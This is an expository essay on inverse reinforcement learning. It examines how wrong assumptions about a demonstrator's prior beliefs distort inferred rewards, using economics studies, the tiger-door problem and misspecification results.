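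In a model where a household has three possible income levels and the wife either works or stays at home, there are 22 unknowns: her beliefs about 18 transition probabilities, three rewards and a discount factor. Because probabilities add up to 1, only 16 of these are independent, but the analyst observes just three numbers, the probability that she works at each income level. If the analyst assumes rational expectations, her beliefs match the actual transition probabilities, so all 18 can be estimated from the data. If the analyst also assumes a discount factor, three unknown rewards are left to match three choice probabilities.

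A good fit is then little evidence of whether the beliefs were right. Rawat and Rust point out that an analyst can always set the reward for an action to the logarithm of how often people choose it. That reward fits any behaviour perfectly but is generally not the true one.

The assumption is easy to miss in newer "model-free" IRL methods, which learn from recorded transitions without an explicit model of the environment. Rawat and Rust note that this implicitly assumes rational expectations. One of their examples is a model by Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) of people who read serialised fiction and decide after each episode whether to continue. The method uses the episodes that actually followed, as if readers had anticipated them correctly on average. If readers were too hopeful about the next episode, the method would overestimate how much they enjoyed the current one.

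### Tennis servers

The analyst can also fix the reward and estimate the beliefs. Professional tennis suits this approach because the rules define winning. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) studied whether top players aim their serves well. A server can aim to the receiver's left or right, or at the body. If he mixes the three properly, each should give him the same chance of winning the game, because otherwise he could gain by using the best one more often.

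For most of the elite players they studied, Anderson and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that every kind of serve was equally likely to succeed. They then estimated how often each kind succeeds and calculated the best serving plan given those rates. If the receiver kept playing the same way, the plan would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%, and Djokovic's against Nadal from 83% to 93.7%. A real opponent would eventually notice the new pattern and adapt, so they don't recommend that players adopt the plan.

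The players could have served badly because they planned badly or because they misjudged the odds. Anderson and colleagues fitted three models, in which the server tries to win the current serve, the current point or the whole game, and estimated the odds he must have believed under each. They nearly always rejected the whole-game model, because it required servers to be too pessimistic about their chances. The current-point model usually fitted best. In it, the server's choices are almost optimal given his beliefs, but those beliefs are wrong. Anderson and colleagues conclude that false beliefs, not an inability to optimise, explain most of the lost games.

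A learner that assumed correct beliefs and inferred the reward would have had to conclude that the players liked something about their less successful serves. However, the tennis study also shows that knowing the reward is not quite enough to identify the players' beliefs, because the estimates depend on how far ahead the analyst assumes the server is planning.

Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) reached a different conclusion about the serves themselves. In nearly 500,000 serves, they found equal success rates across directions, and better players conformed more closely to the theory. Anderson and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to their own modelling of the whole service game, where small advantages accumulate, so a server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins 62.3% of games. Their tests also include serves at the body, which the first of the earlier studies left out.

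### Women's expectations about household income

In *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations*, An, Hu and Xiao (2018) estimated beliefs and rewards together. They started with 1,767 women aged 39 to 60 from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American survey, and kept those with at least six years of records. They sorted household income into three groups: up to $17,000, $17,000 to $150,000, and above $150,000. In their model, the household decides each year whether the wife will work, taking into account how her job would affect its future income.

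The method relies on the fact that the women are approaching the end of their working lives, which the model sets at 60. Let u(x) be the reward for working at income level x, with the reward for staying at home set to zero. Let s be the household's believed transition probabilities, β the discount factor and Vₜ₊₁ the value of next year's position. Then

log odds of working in year t = u(x) + β Σₓ′ [s(x′|x, work) − s(x′|x, home)] × Vₜ₊₁(x′)

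An and colleagues assume that u and s stay the same from year to year, so u(x) disappears when they subtract one year's equation from the next. Any change in how often women with the same income work must then come from the change in V, multiplied by what they believe a job does to their income.

Suppose there are two income levels and the discount factor β is 0.95. As retirement approaches, the advantage of being on the higher level next year shrinks by 1, and the log odds of working fall by 0.19. The household must then believe that a job raises its chance of reaching the higher level by 0.2, since 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. The analyst can't observe the advantage directly, but later choices reflect it, so An and colleagues can eliminate it by combining several years of data. With three income levels, they need six years.

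The equations contain only differences between beliefs, so the analyst has to learn some of the beliefs from another source or assume them. An and colleagues assume that high-income households with a working wife know the true odds for the following year. They also fix the discount factor and the distribution of the random shocks to the reward, and assume that all the women share the same beliefs and never revise them.

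The estimated beliefs are far from the real frequencies. Households in one group thought they had about a 56% chance of staying in the same income group the following year, when the real figure was about 92%. (An and colleagues give these numbers both for medium-income households where the wife worked and for low-income households where she didn't, so one of the descriptions is probably a mistake.) High-income households where the wife didn't work thought they had a 45% chance of falling into the lowest income group, when the real figure was 0.7%.

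The 45% is hard to take literally, because it implies that households with more than $150,000 a year thought they had an almost even chance of having $17,000 or less a year later, while similar households in which the wife worked had perfectly accurate expectations. The assumption that tastes stay constant may be responsible. If women grow tired of work as they get older, u falls, but the method holds tastes constant and so has to attribute the change to beliefs. As with the assumption of symmetric prizes, a false restriction on the reward can make households' beliefs look false.

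Estimating beliefs instead of assuming rational expectations changed the estimated reward. High-income women appeared to value working most under rational expectations, but medium-income women did under the estimated beliefs. In both cases, low-income women appeared to prefer not working.

An and colleagues then simulated what would happen if the women learned the true odds. At age 55, the proportion of low-income women who work would rise from 45.9% to 47.5%. It would rise by about 2% of its previous level for medium-income women and fall by about 6% for high-income women. These are small changes for such large errors in belief. One reason is that the simulations cover the last six years before retirement, when the future matters least. But if very different beliefs lead to nearly the same choices, we can't infer much about people's beliefs from their choices.

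Estimates from the same paper's simulated data were also imprecise. With 2,500 people observed for six years, and the same kind of assumption about which beliefs are known, the standard error for one of the believed probabilities was still 0.37. Most of the real records were longer than six years, which helps precision, but they covered fewer than 2,500 women.

Those simulations give better evidence of how much a wrong assumption about beliefs distorts the estimated reward. When the simulated people had false beliefs and the analyst assumed rational expectations, the estimates of the three reward parameters were off by 27%, 40% and 22%. Increasing the sample from 300 people to 2,500 did not reduce the errors. When An and colleagues estimated the beliefs as well, their reward estimates were close to the true values.

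### Shoppers who start with a prior

A shopper who has never tried a brand of coffee starts with a prior about its quality, and each cup gives her a noisy observation of it. The quality is a static hidden state, like the tiger's position. Buying the coffee combines listening and opening the door, because it gives her both information and a reward. Marketing researchers fit such models to scanner panels, which record what the same households buy over time.

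The difficulty is that stable tastes can look like learning. In a market with two brands, suppose half the shoppers prefer A and half prefer B, everyone already knows her own taste, and each buys her favourite 90% of the time. An analyst who assumes that they all have the same taste will see this:

| Purchases so far | Chance that the next purchase is A |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One of A | 82% |
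| Two of A | 89% |
| Three of A | 90% |

Nobody has learned anything, although people appear to start out unsure, try A, and grow more confident that it is good. The analyst has attributed a difference in rewards to a vague prior and a series of good experiences with the coffee.

Shin, Misra and Horsky (2012), in *Disentangling Preferences and Learning in Brand Choice Models*, tested how much this matters. They had both purchase records and survey answers about brand preferences for the same consumers, so they could fit a learning model with and without the survey. Without it, the model "vastly overstated" how much people were learning about packaged goods. Adding the survey greatly reduced the evidence of learning across the whole group and changed the estimates of who was learning what.

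Shin and colleagues trace the problem partly to initial conditions. A scanner panel rarely starts with a household's first purchase. By the time the records begin, someone who likes strong coffee has probably tried the strong brands and formed a view of them, so her beliefs at the start of the data depend on her tastes. Evans and colleagues' model of the diner and the noodle shop treats beliefs and preferences as independent in the learner's hyperprior, which is a poor assumption for a regular customer, though it may be reasonable for someone new to town.

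*Observed and Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity in Brand-Choice Models*, an earlier paper that also combines survey and scanner data, found a similar bias without modelling learning. The standard model, which infers preferences from purchases alone, understated the importance of brand preferences and overstated both loyalty and price sensitivity.

Both comparisons show that a learning model can fit purchase records well while misjudging how much taste and belief each contributed to the purchases. They used surveys of preferences, so they don't directly test what happens when an analyst measures the prior. The review *Learning Models* suggests collecting direct measures of signals, perceptions and expectations, which would help by providing data on beliefs.

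The same problem arises when shoppers decide whether to keep looking for a lower price. Suppose a shop charges $100, and a second shop is equally likely to charge $80 or $120. Checking the second shop is worth $10 on average, because it gives the shopper a 50% chance of saving $20. If she buys at the first shop without checking, an analyst who assumes she knows these odds will conclude that the time and effort of the trip were worth at least $10 to her. But if she thought the chance of the lower price was only 10%, checking was worth $2 to her, and the time and effort may have been worth little more than that. Her pessimistic belief about prices corresponds to the tip-off in the door problem, and the time and effort of the trip correspond to the penalty for listening.

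### Asking people what they expect

The economist Charles Manski recommends asking people about their beliefs instead of inferring them from choices. The thesis *Expectation, Anticipation, and Identification* describes three decades of surveys in which economists have asked people to put probabilities on important events in their own lives. An analyst can use the answers to replace or check an assumption about beliefs.

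An elderly woman who spends her savings slowly may want to leave money to her children, or she may expect to live to 100. *Subjective Mortality Risk and Bequests* (2004) fits a model of saving to survey data on people's wealth and their own estimates of their chances of survival, and finds that the desire to leave a bequest is small on average. The model also predicted wealth outside the sample better with these estimates than with standard life tables.

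A person's beliefs can differ from a life table and still be calibrated, because the table gives the average for a group and she knows something about her own health. The demonstrator with the daily tips differed from the tiger's overall frequencies for the same reason. But sometimes people's average beliefs are wrong. An and colleagues cite work by Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2017), who compared survey answers with actuarial statistics. Mistaken beliefs about survival led the young to save 30% too little and retirees to draw down their assets 15% too slowly.

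Few datasets include surveys, and as An and colleagues point out, nobody can go back and survey the people in a historical dataset. The same applies to most recorded demonstrations that an IRL learner might use.

### What carries over to an unknown b0

| Work | What the belief is about | How the analyst deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Dynamics: how likely each serve is to succeed | Estimates it with the reward fixed |
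| An and colleagues | Dynamics: how income changes | Estimates it with the reward |
| *Subjective Mortality Risk and Bequests* | Dynamics: the chance of surviving | Takes it from a survey |
| Shin and colleagues | Initial belief: how good a brand is | Infers it from purchases, with preferences taken from a survey |

Only the last row is about b0 in the strict sense, but the line between the two kinds of belief is partly a modelling choice. For example, a server doesn't know how well a serve to the left works against a particular opponent, although the answer is fixed. If the analyst modelled the server as learning this during the match, it would become a static hidden state and the server's first guess would be a prior. Neither Anderson and colleagues nor An and colleagues model such learning.

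An and colleagues' method does not transfer to the door problem. It works because a household's income is visible and keeps changing, and because the time left before retirement gets shorter. With a static hidden state, a change in the time left would not help separate the prior from the reward, at least for a rational demonstrator, because the rescaling multiplies every reward she can get in one state by the same factor, however many steps remain.

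The tennis method transfers better. If the learner knows the reward and λ, and the demonstrator starts every episode with the same prior, the learner can estimate that prior from how often she skips the sound. At the stated rewards with λ = 10, if she opens the right-hand door at once in 2% of episodes, her prior for "tiger on the left" is about 0.5, and if she does so in 17%, it is about 0.7. But a rate of 52% fits every prior from 0.85 upwards, where one sound is worthless to her, so the learner could tell that she was confident but not how confident.

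### The case for assuming rational expectations

Defenders of rational expectations can argue that the alternatives are worse. The assumption supplies most of the numbers that can't be inferred from choices, using data that anyone can check. An analyst who drops it needs other assumptions. An and colleagues had to assume that tastes don't change with age and that one kind of household has accurate beliefs about the future, and neither assumption is obviously safer than rational expectations. Unrestricted beliefs can also explain almost anything. Few economists would accept as a finding that rich households believe they have a 45% chance of ruin, but the method can't rule it out.

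Estimating beliefs, rather than assuming they were correct, also made the reward estimates less precise when An and colleagues simulated people whose beliefs were correct. Even with 2,500 people, the standard error for one reward parameter rose from 0.08 to 0.11.

Rawat and Rust point to Todd and Wolpin (2006), who fitted a structural model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. This suggests that the assumptions in such models can be close enough to the truth for some purposes.

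The best argument that the assumption might be true, rather than just convenient, is that people learn. Manski showed how one generation could acquire correct expectations by watching the previous one, and that this fails if conditions change between the two or if the younger generation can't see everything that happened to the older one. The tennis study seems to weaken the argument further. Professional servers repeat the same decision thousands of times, with a lot of money at stake and immediate results, and if Anderson and colleagues are right, most of them still have the odds wrong. A demonstrator who faces the two doors once has had no chance to learn how often the tiger is on the left.

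## What can a learner do when the prior stays uncertain?

Often the learner has no survey of the demonstrator's beliefs and no reason to think that experience has corrected them. It then has four main options.

| Response | What it requires | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the demonstrator the odds before she acts | Access to her beforehand, and her trust | She keeps her own opinion, or the record already exists |
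| Average over a hyperprior | A probability for every possible b0 | The hyperprior decides the answer when her behaviour carries little information |
| Report the range of rewards that fit | A set of plausible priors, without probabilities | A single confident prior in the set can remove the bound |
| Use only her later behaviour | A hidden state that changes, and long records | A static hidden state never lets the prior fade reliably |

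### Telling the demonstrator the odds

An experimenter can set b0 to 0.5 with the coin flip described earlier, if the demonstrator trusts the coin, and then charge her for listening and raise the charge until she stops. At a prior of 0.5, the sound is worth 35% of D, the difference between the treasure's reward and the tiger's, so a rational demonstrator stops listening when the charge reaches 38.5. Dividing 38.5 by 0.35 gives a D of 110, so the tiger's reward is −100.

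The experimenter could instead keep the charge at 1 and raise the stated odds, but this works less well because a small error in the point where she stops listening would greatly change the estimate of D. With the coin, misjudging the charge by 5% changes the estimate by 5%.

Both designs depend on her believing what she is told. Suppose she sees the coin land but still believes, on a hunch, that the tiger is on the left with probability 0.7. She stops listening at a charge of 16.5, and a learner that assumes 0.5 calculates that D is 47 and the tiger's reward is −37. If she favours one door, that gives some warning of the error, because she has no reason to favour either door once she stops listening if she trusts the coin and the prizes are symmetric.

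### Choosing a hyperprior

When learning from recorded behaviour, the learner can use a hyperprior to average over the demonstrator's possible priors, but it has to choose that hyperprior. In the joint-inference example, after the demonstrator opened the right-hand door immediately, the probability that the tiger's reward was −100 was 42% under one hyperprior and 24% under another.

Few people form beliefs in a way that makes every value of b0 equally likely, so a uniform hyperprior is less cautious than it seems. It is often easier to list the ways the demonstrator could have formed her belief. She may have had a reliable tip, a poor one or none, and each possibility implies a value of b0. The weights on these possibilities are still guesses, but someone can check them by investigating how common such tips are, which isn't possible for the assumption that b0 is uniform.

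A hyperprior that looks neutral in one setting may not be neutral in another. Suppose the learner groups demonstrators by whether they would listen, open the left-hand door or open the right-hand door at the stated rewards, then gives the three groups equal weight, spread evenly within each group. If the penalty for listening rises from 1 to 20, the same hyperprior gives 42% to demonstrators who would open each door and 16% to those who would listen. Similarly, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* proves that a prior over rewards built for one environment can favour one policy over another in a second environment that differs only in how it discounts later rewards.

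### Reporting a range

A learner that doesn't trust any hyperprior can repeat the inference for each plausible b0 and report how the answer changes. Suppose again that the demonstrator opens the right-hand door without listening, and let m be the assumed probability that she gave to the tiger being on the left. If she is rational and m is below 0.85, the tiger's reward r must satisfy

r ≥ 10 − 1/(0.85 − m)

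The last column of the table shows the result when she is no longer assumed to be rational. Here the demonstrator is softmax with λ = 10, and the learner initially considers r = 0 and r = −100 equally likely.

| Assumed prior m | Lowest r that fits a rational demonstrator | Probability of r = 0 rather than −100 under softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 93% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 84% |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 68% |
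| 0.8 | −10 | 51% |
| 0.84 | −90 | 45% |
| 0.85 | No limit | 44% |
| 0.95 | No limit | 45% |

As the prior rises, the lower bound on r falls slowly, then steeply. It reaches the true value of −100 at a prior of about 0.841 and disappears at 0.85, where one sound can no longer change which door the demonstrator should open. A learner that considers priors from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore gives a specific but wrong lower limit of −10, while one that considers priors up to 0.95 can't give a lower limit.

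When r is −10, an agent that has to open a single door or walk away should open a door if it is at least 50% sure of finding the treasure there. If r has no lower limit and the agent guards against the worst case, it will walk away unless it is certain.

The learner can report the prior at which the conclusion changes, which is more useful than the full range. Here, either the demonstrator was at least 84% sure that the tiger was on the left, or she minds the tiger less than a reward of −100 would imply. A reader who knows that tip-offs are common can use this to judge which explanation is more likely.

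If she listens first, the range stays much more informative. The inequality reverses, so r can be at most 10 − 1/(0.85 − m), assuming she doesn't prefer the tiger to the treasure. Priors of 0.85 or more are ruled out because a rational demonstrator who held one wouldn't listen. The weakest remaining limit comes from m = 0.5, so r is at most 7.1 whichever prior in the set is right.

### Relying on later behaviour

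If the hidden state changes enough that later beliefs barely depend on b0, the learner can discard the early choices. When the tiger swaps doors with probability 0.25 at each step, beliefs that start at 0.95 and 0.5 differ by only 0.014 after five steps without sounds.

Discarding the early visits requires long records. The typical patient in the Alzheimer's data had three consecutive visits, so almost nothing would remain. Discarding visits also corrects only the starting belief, not the errors in the dynamics that Zolnouri and Cayci study, which recur at every update.

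### Measuring what the record leaves out

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much of the information a demonstrator had might be missing from the learner's dataset. In the paper's example, doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B to the rest. If the dataset omits blood pressure, ordinary IRL may conclude that B is better and that doctors make a mistake 25% of the time.

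Benac and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that the experts acted almost optimally on what they knew. They then look for the smallest change to the reward in each episode that would make the recorded actions look optimal. For episode n, recorded observation x and action a, the reward is

r(x,a) + Σₖ κ(x,μₖ) × zₙ(k,a)

The first term is a base reward shared by all episodes. The second adds adjustments around K chosen points μₖ, and κ shrinks as x moves away from each point. The number zₙ(k,a) sets the size of the adjustment for action a near μₖ. Their measure of missing information is the sum of the absolute values of these numbers, averaged over episodes.

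The algorithm first sets every adjustment to zero and fits the base reward by ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL. It then freezes that reward and fits the adjustments, with a penalty on their size. Because the base reward is frozen, the adjustments can explain only what the recorded observations could not.

They tested the method on three simulated navigation tasks, a simulator of brain-tumour treatment and records of 1,684 intensive-care stays. Each simulated dataset had 500 expert trajectories. The intensive-care records covered decisions about whether to treat low blood pressure with fluids, drugs, both or neither. In the table, accuracy means the share of expert actions that the model matched. For navigation, it covers only the places where hidden information affected the choice.

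| Setting | Accuracy, ordinary IRL | Accuracy with adjustments | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one hidden choice | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two choices with one hidden cause | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two choices with separate causes | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Tumour simulator, one weak variable missing | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Tumour simulator, only time recorded | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
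| Intensive care, all recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, only time | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The higher accuracy is weak evidence, because the method fits separate adjustments to each episode and could in principle encode every action in them. The sizes of the adjustments are stronger evidence. Two choices with one hidden cause needed no larger an adjustment than a single choice, while two with separate causes needed more than twice as much. In intensive care, adding variables that barely predict treatment left the size almost unchanged, while adding the useful ones cut it by more than half. The sizes are comparable only at a fixed level of choice noise, because changing that level rescales the adjustments.

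Benac and colleagues exclude cases in which neither the expert nor the analyst can see part of the state, such as the tiger's position, and they don't model beliefs. Their method could still respond to some errors in b0. If the demonstrator gets a new tip each day, she opens different doors in episodes that look identical in the record. The method would need large adjustments to explain this, which would correctly indicate that something was missing.

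If the demonstrator holds the same false belief in every episode, it affects her behavior consistently, so the base reward can absorb the effect in the first phase and leave little for the adjustments to explain. The measurement can therefore be small even if the assumed b0 is wrong, and unrecorded observations or differences in taste could make it large even if b0 is right. The method also can't tell a true tip from a false one, since it assumes that experts act well on whatever they know.

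### Good predictions from wrong values

Steinhardt and Evans explain that a learner can't rely on predictive accuracy to find such errors. The learner observes actions but never values, so fitting the data selects only for accurate predictions of actions. As in their example of the 99 boring days, a model with the wrong goals can lose very little accuracy, and can even predict better than one that has the right goals but is slightly wrong elsewhere.

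Steinhardt and Evans use an example from language modelling to argue that a learner may not eventually settle on the right goals, even if those goals explain the details better. Linguistic theory says sentences have a tree structure, yet models that treated text as a simple sequence predicted the next word better than models built on trees.

They also simulate a learner watching Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last possible day. One model assumes that she is rational apart from softmax noise. After six days of delay, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finishes, it attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns to roughly its original estimate. A second model allows that she may discount later rewards hyperbolically, and it never assigns a high probability to her not caring. This supports averaging over uncertain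 traits, though the uncertain trait in this simulation is her discounting, not her prior.

The learner may also be wrong about the demonstrator's options. If the demonstrator in the door problem didn't know that she could listen, she would seem as unafraid of tigers as if she had received an unrecorded tip. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies this kind of mistake, which in some cases is catastrophic for the inferred reward.

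Testing the model on held-out episodes helps little when those episodes come from the same situation. The learner that wrongly set r to about −10 for the demonstrator who gets daily tips will predict her first actions as well in new episodes as in the old ones, because she will still be getting the tips.

A better test changes her information but keeps her rewards the same. Suppose the experimenter stops the tips and places the tiger by coin flip. With r = −100 and λ = 10, she should listen in 95.5% of episodes, while the learner with r = −10 predicts about 47.5%. If she listens in four episodes in a row, the evidence favours the true explanation by about 16 to 1, whereas first actions from the original situation could not distinguish the two explanations, however many the learner observed.

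Changing what someone knows can separate a false belief from a preference, but this test doesn't show which of their stable habits reflect what they value. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed. A model in which he values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour across many changed situations, but he may be addicted or in denial.

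### How small an error can matter

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which errors in a model of behaviour still let the learner infer a reward that ranks policies correctly. For the softmax model, the only such error is a wrong noise level, which just multiplies the rewards by a positive number. If the learner only needs the reward to identify the best policies, the softmax model works for any demonstrator who has some chance of taking every action but takes the best ones most often. The model of a perfectly rational demonstrator tolerates no error by either standard.

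In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that a nearly correct model of the environment doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way. If the learner's transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, it can't guarantee a reward within 0.5 of the true one. They also prove that very different rewards can produce almost identical policies, which is another reason to distrust predictive accuracy as evidence of a correct reward.

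These theorems concern fully visible states, so they don't cover b0 directly. Skalse and Abate note that in that setting, a reward that gives the right optimal policies from one starting distribution gives them from any other. Errors about the start still matter under partial observability, because a wrong b0 makes the learner pair every recorded action with the wrong belief. When the state is visible, the learner knows which state each action responded to, wherever the episode began.

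Small errors in b0 can matter for the same reason. Suppose the learner assumes a prior of 0.5 and lets the reward for listening depend on where the tiger is, adding 1,000 when it is on the left and subtracting 1,000 when it is on the right. These changes cancel at 0.5, so the demonstrator's predicted behaviour stays the same and the data can't rule them out. But for a demonstrator with a prior of 0.51 on the left, they add 20 to the expected reward for listening, which would make it far more attractive than opening either door.

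This is a worst case, and few analysts would take such a reward seriously. An analyst can exclude it by requiring the same penalty for listening in both states. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still allowed. Observing behaviour in several environments can also help. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that this can guarantee that a reward transfers even if the data don't fully identify it. The environments' transition probabilities must be linearly independent, so that none is a weighted combination of the others.

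### The case for a simple default

A fixed prior needs less data, and it prevents the learner from explaining away real evidence about the reward. Suppose a demonstrator has a prior of 0.5 and hardly minds tigers, with r = 8 and λ = 1. A learner that uses the uniform default will correctly infer this from a few episodes in which she opens a door at once. A learner that allows for a secret daily tip could also explain those episodes by supposing that she is terrified of tigers but gets tips that are right 95% of the time.

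| | Hardly minds tigers, no tips | Fears tigers, daily tips |
|---|---|---|
| Listens first | 27.0% | 26.9% |
| Opens each door at once | 36.5% | 36.6% |
| After listening, opens the door the sound came from | 19.8% | 18.5% |

The flexible learner would need about 20,000 episodes of actions and sounds alone before the evidence typically favoured the right explanation by 20 to 1. Until then, its answer would depend almost entirely on how likely it initially thought the tips were.

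Learning a model of the demonstrator from data is also difficult in practice. Skalse and Abate cite an experiment by Shah and colleagues (2019), who learned the behaviour model and the reward in separate steps and reported significant problems. Someone who can't collect more data may reasonably prefer a default that errs in a known direction.

The default prior gave the right answer here because it happened to be true. For the demonstrator with tips, a learner using it would be just as confident but wrong. How much that error matters depends on how the inferred reward will be used. Skalse and Abate point out that a learner meant only to imitate the demonstrator doesn't need her true motives. Both explanations in the table reproduce her behaviour almost exactly. But a helper who has no tips and must choose a door for her should open one at once if she hardly minds tigers and listen first if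 she fears them.
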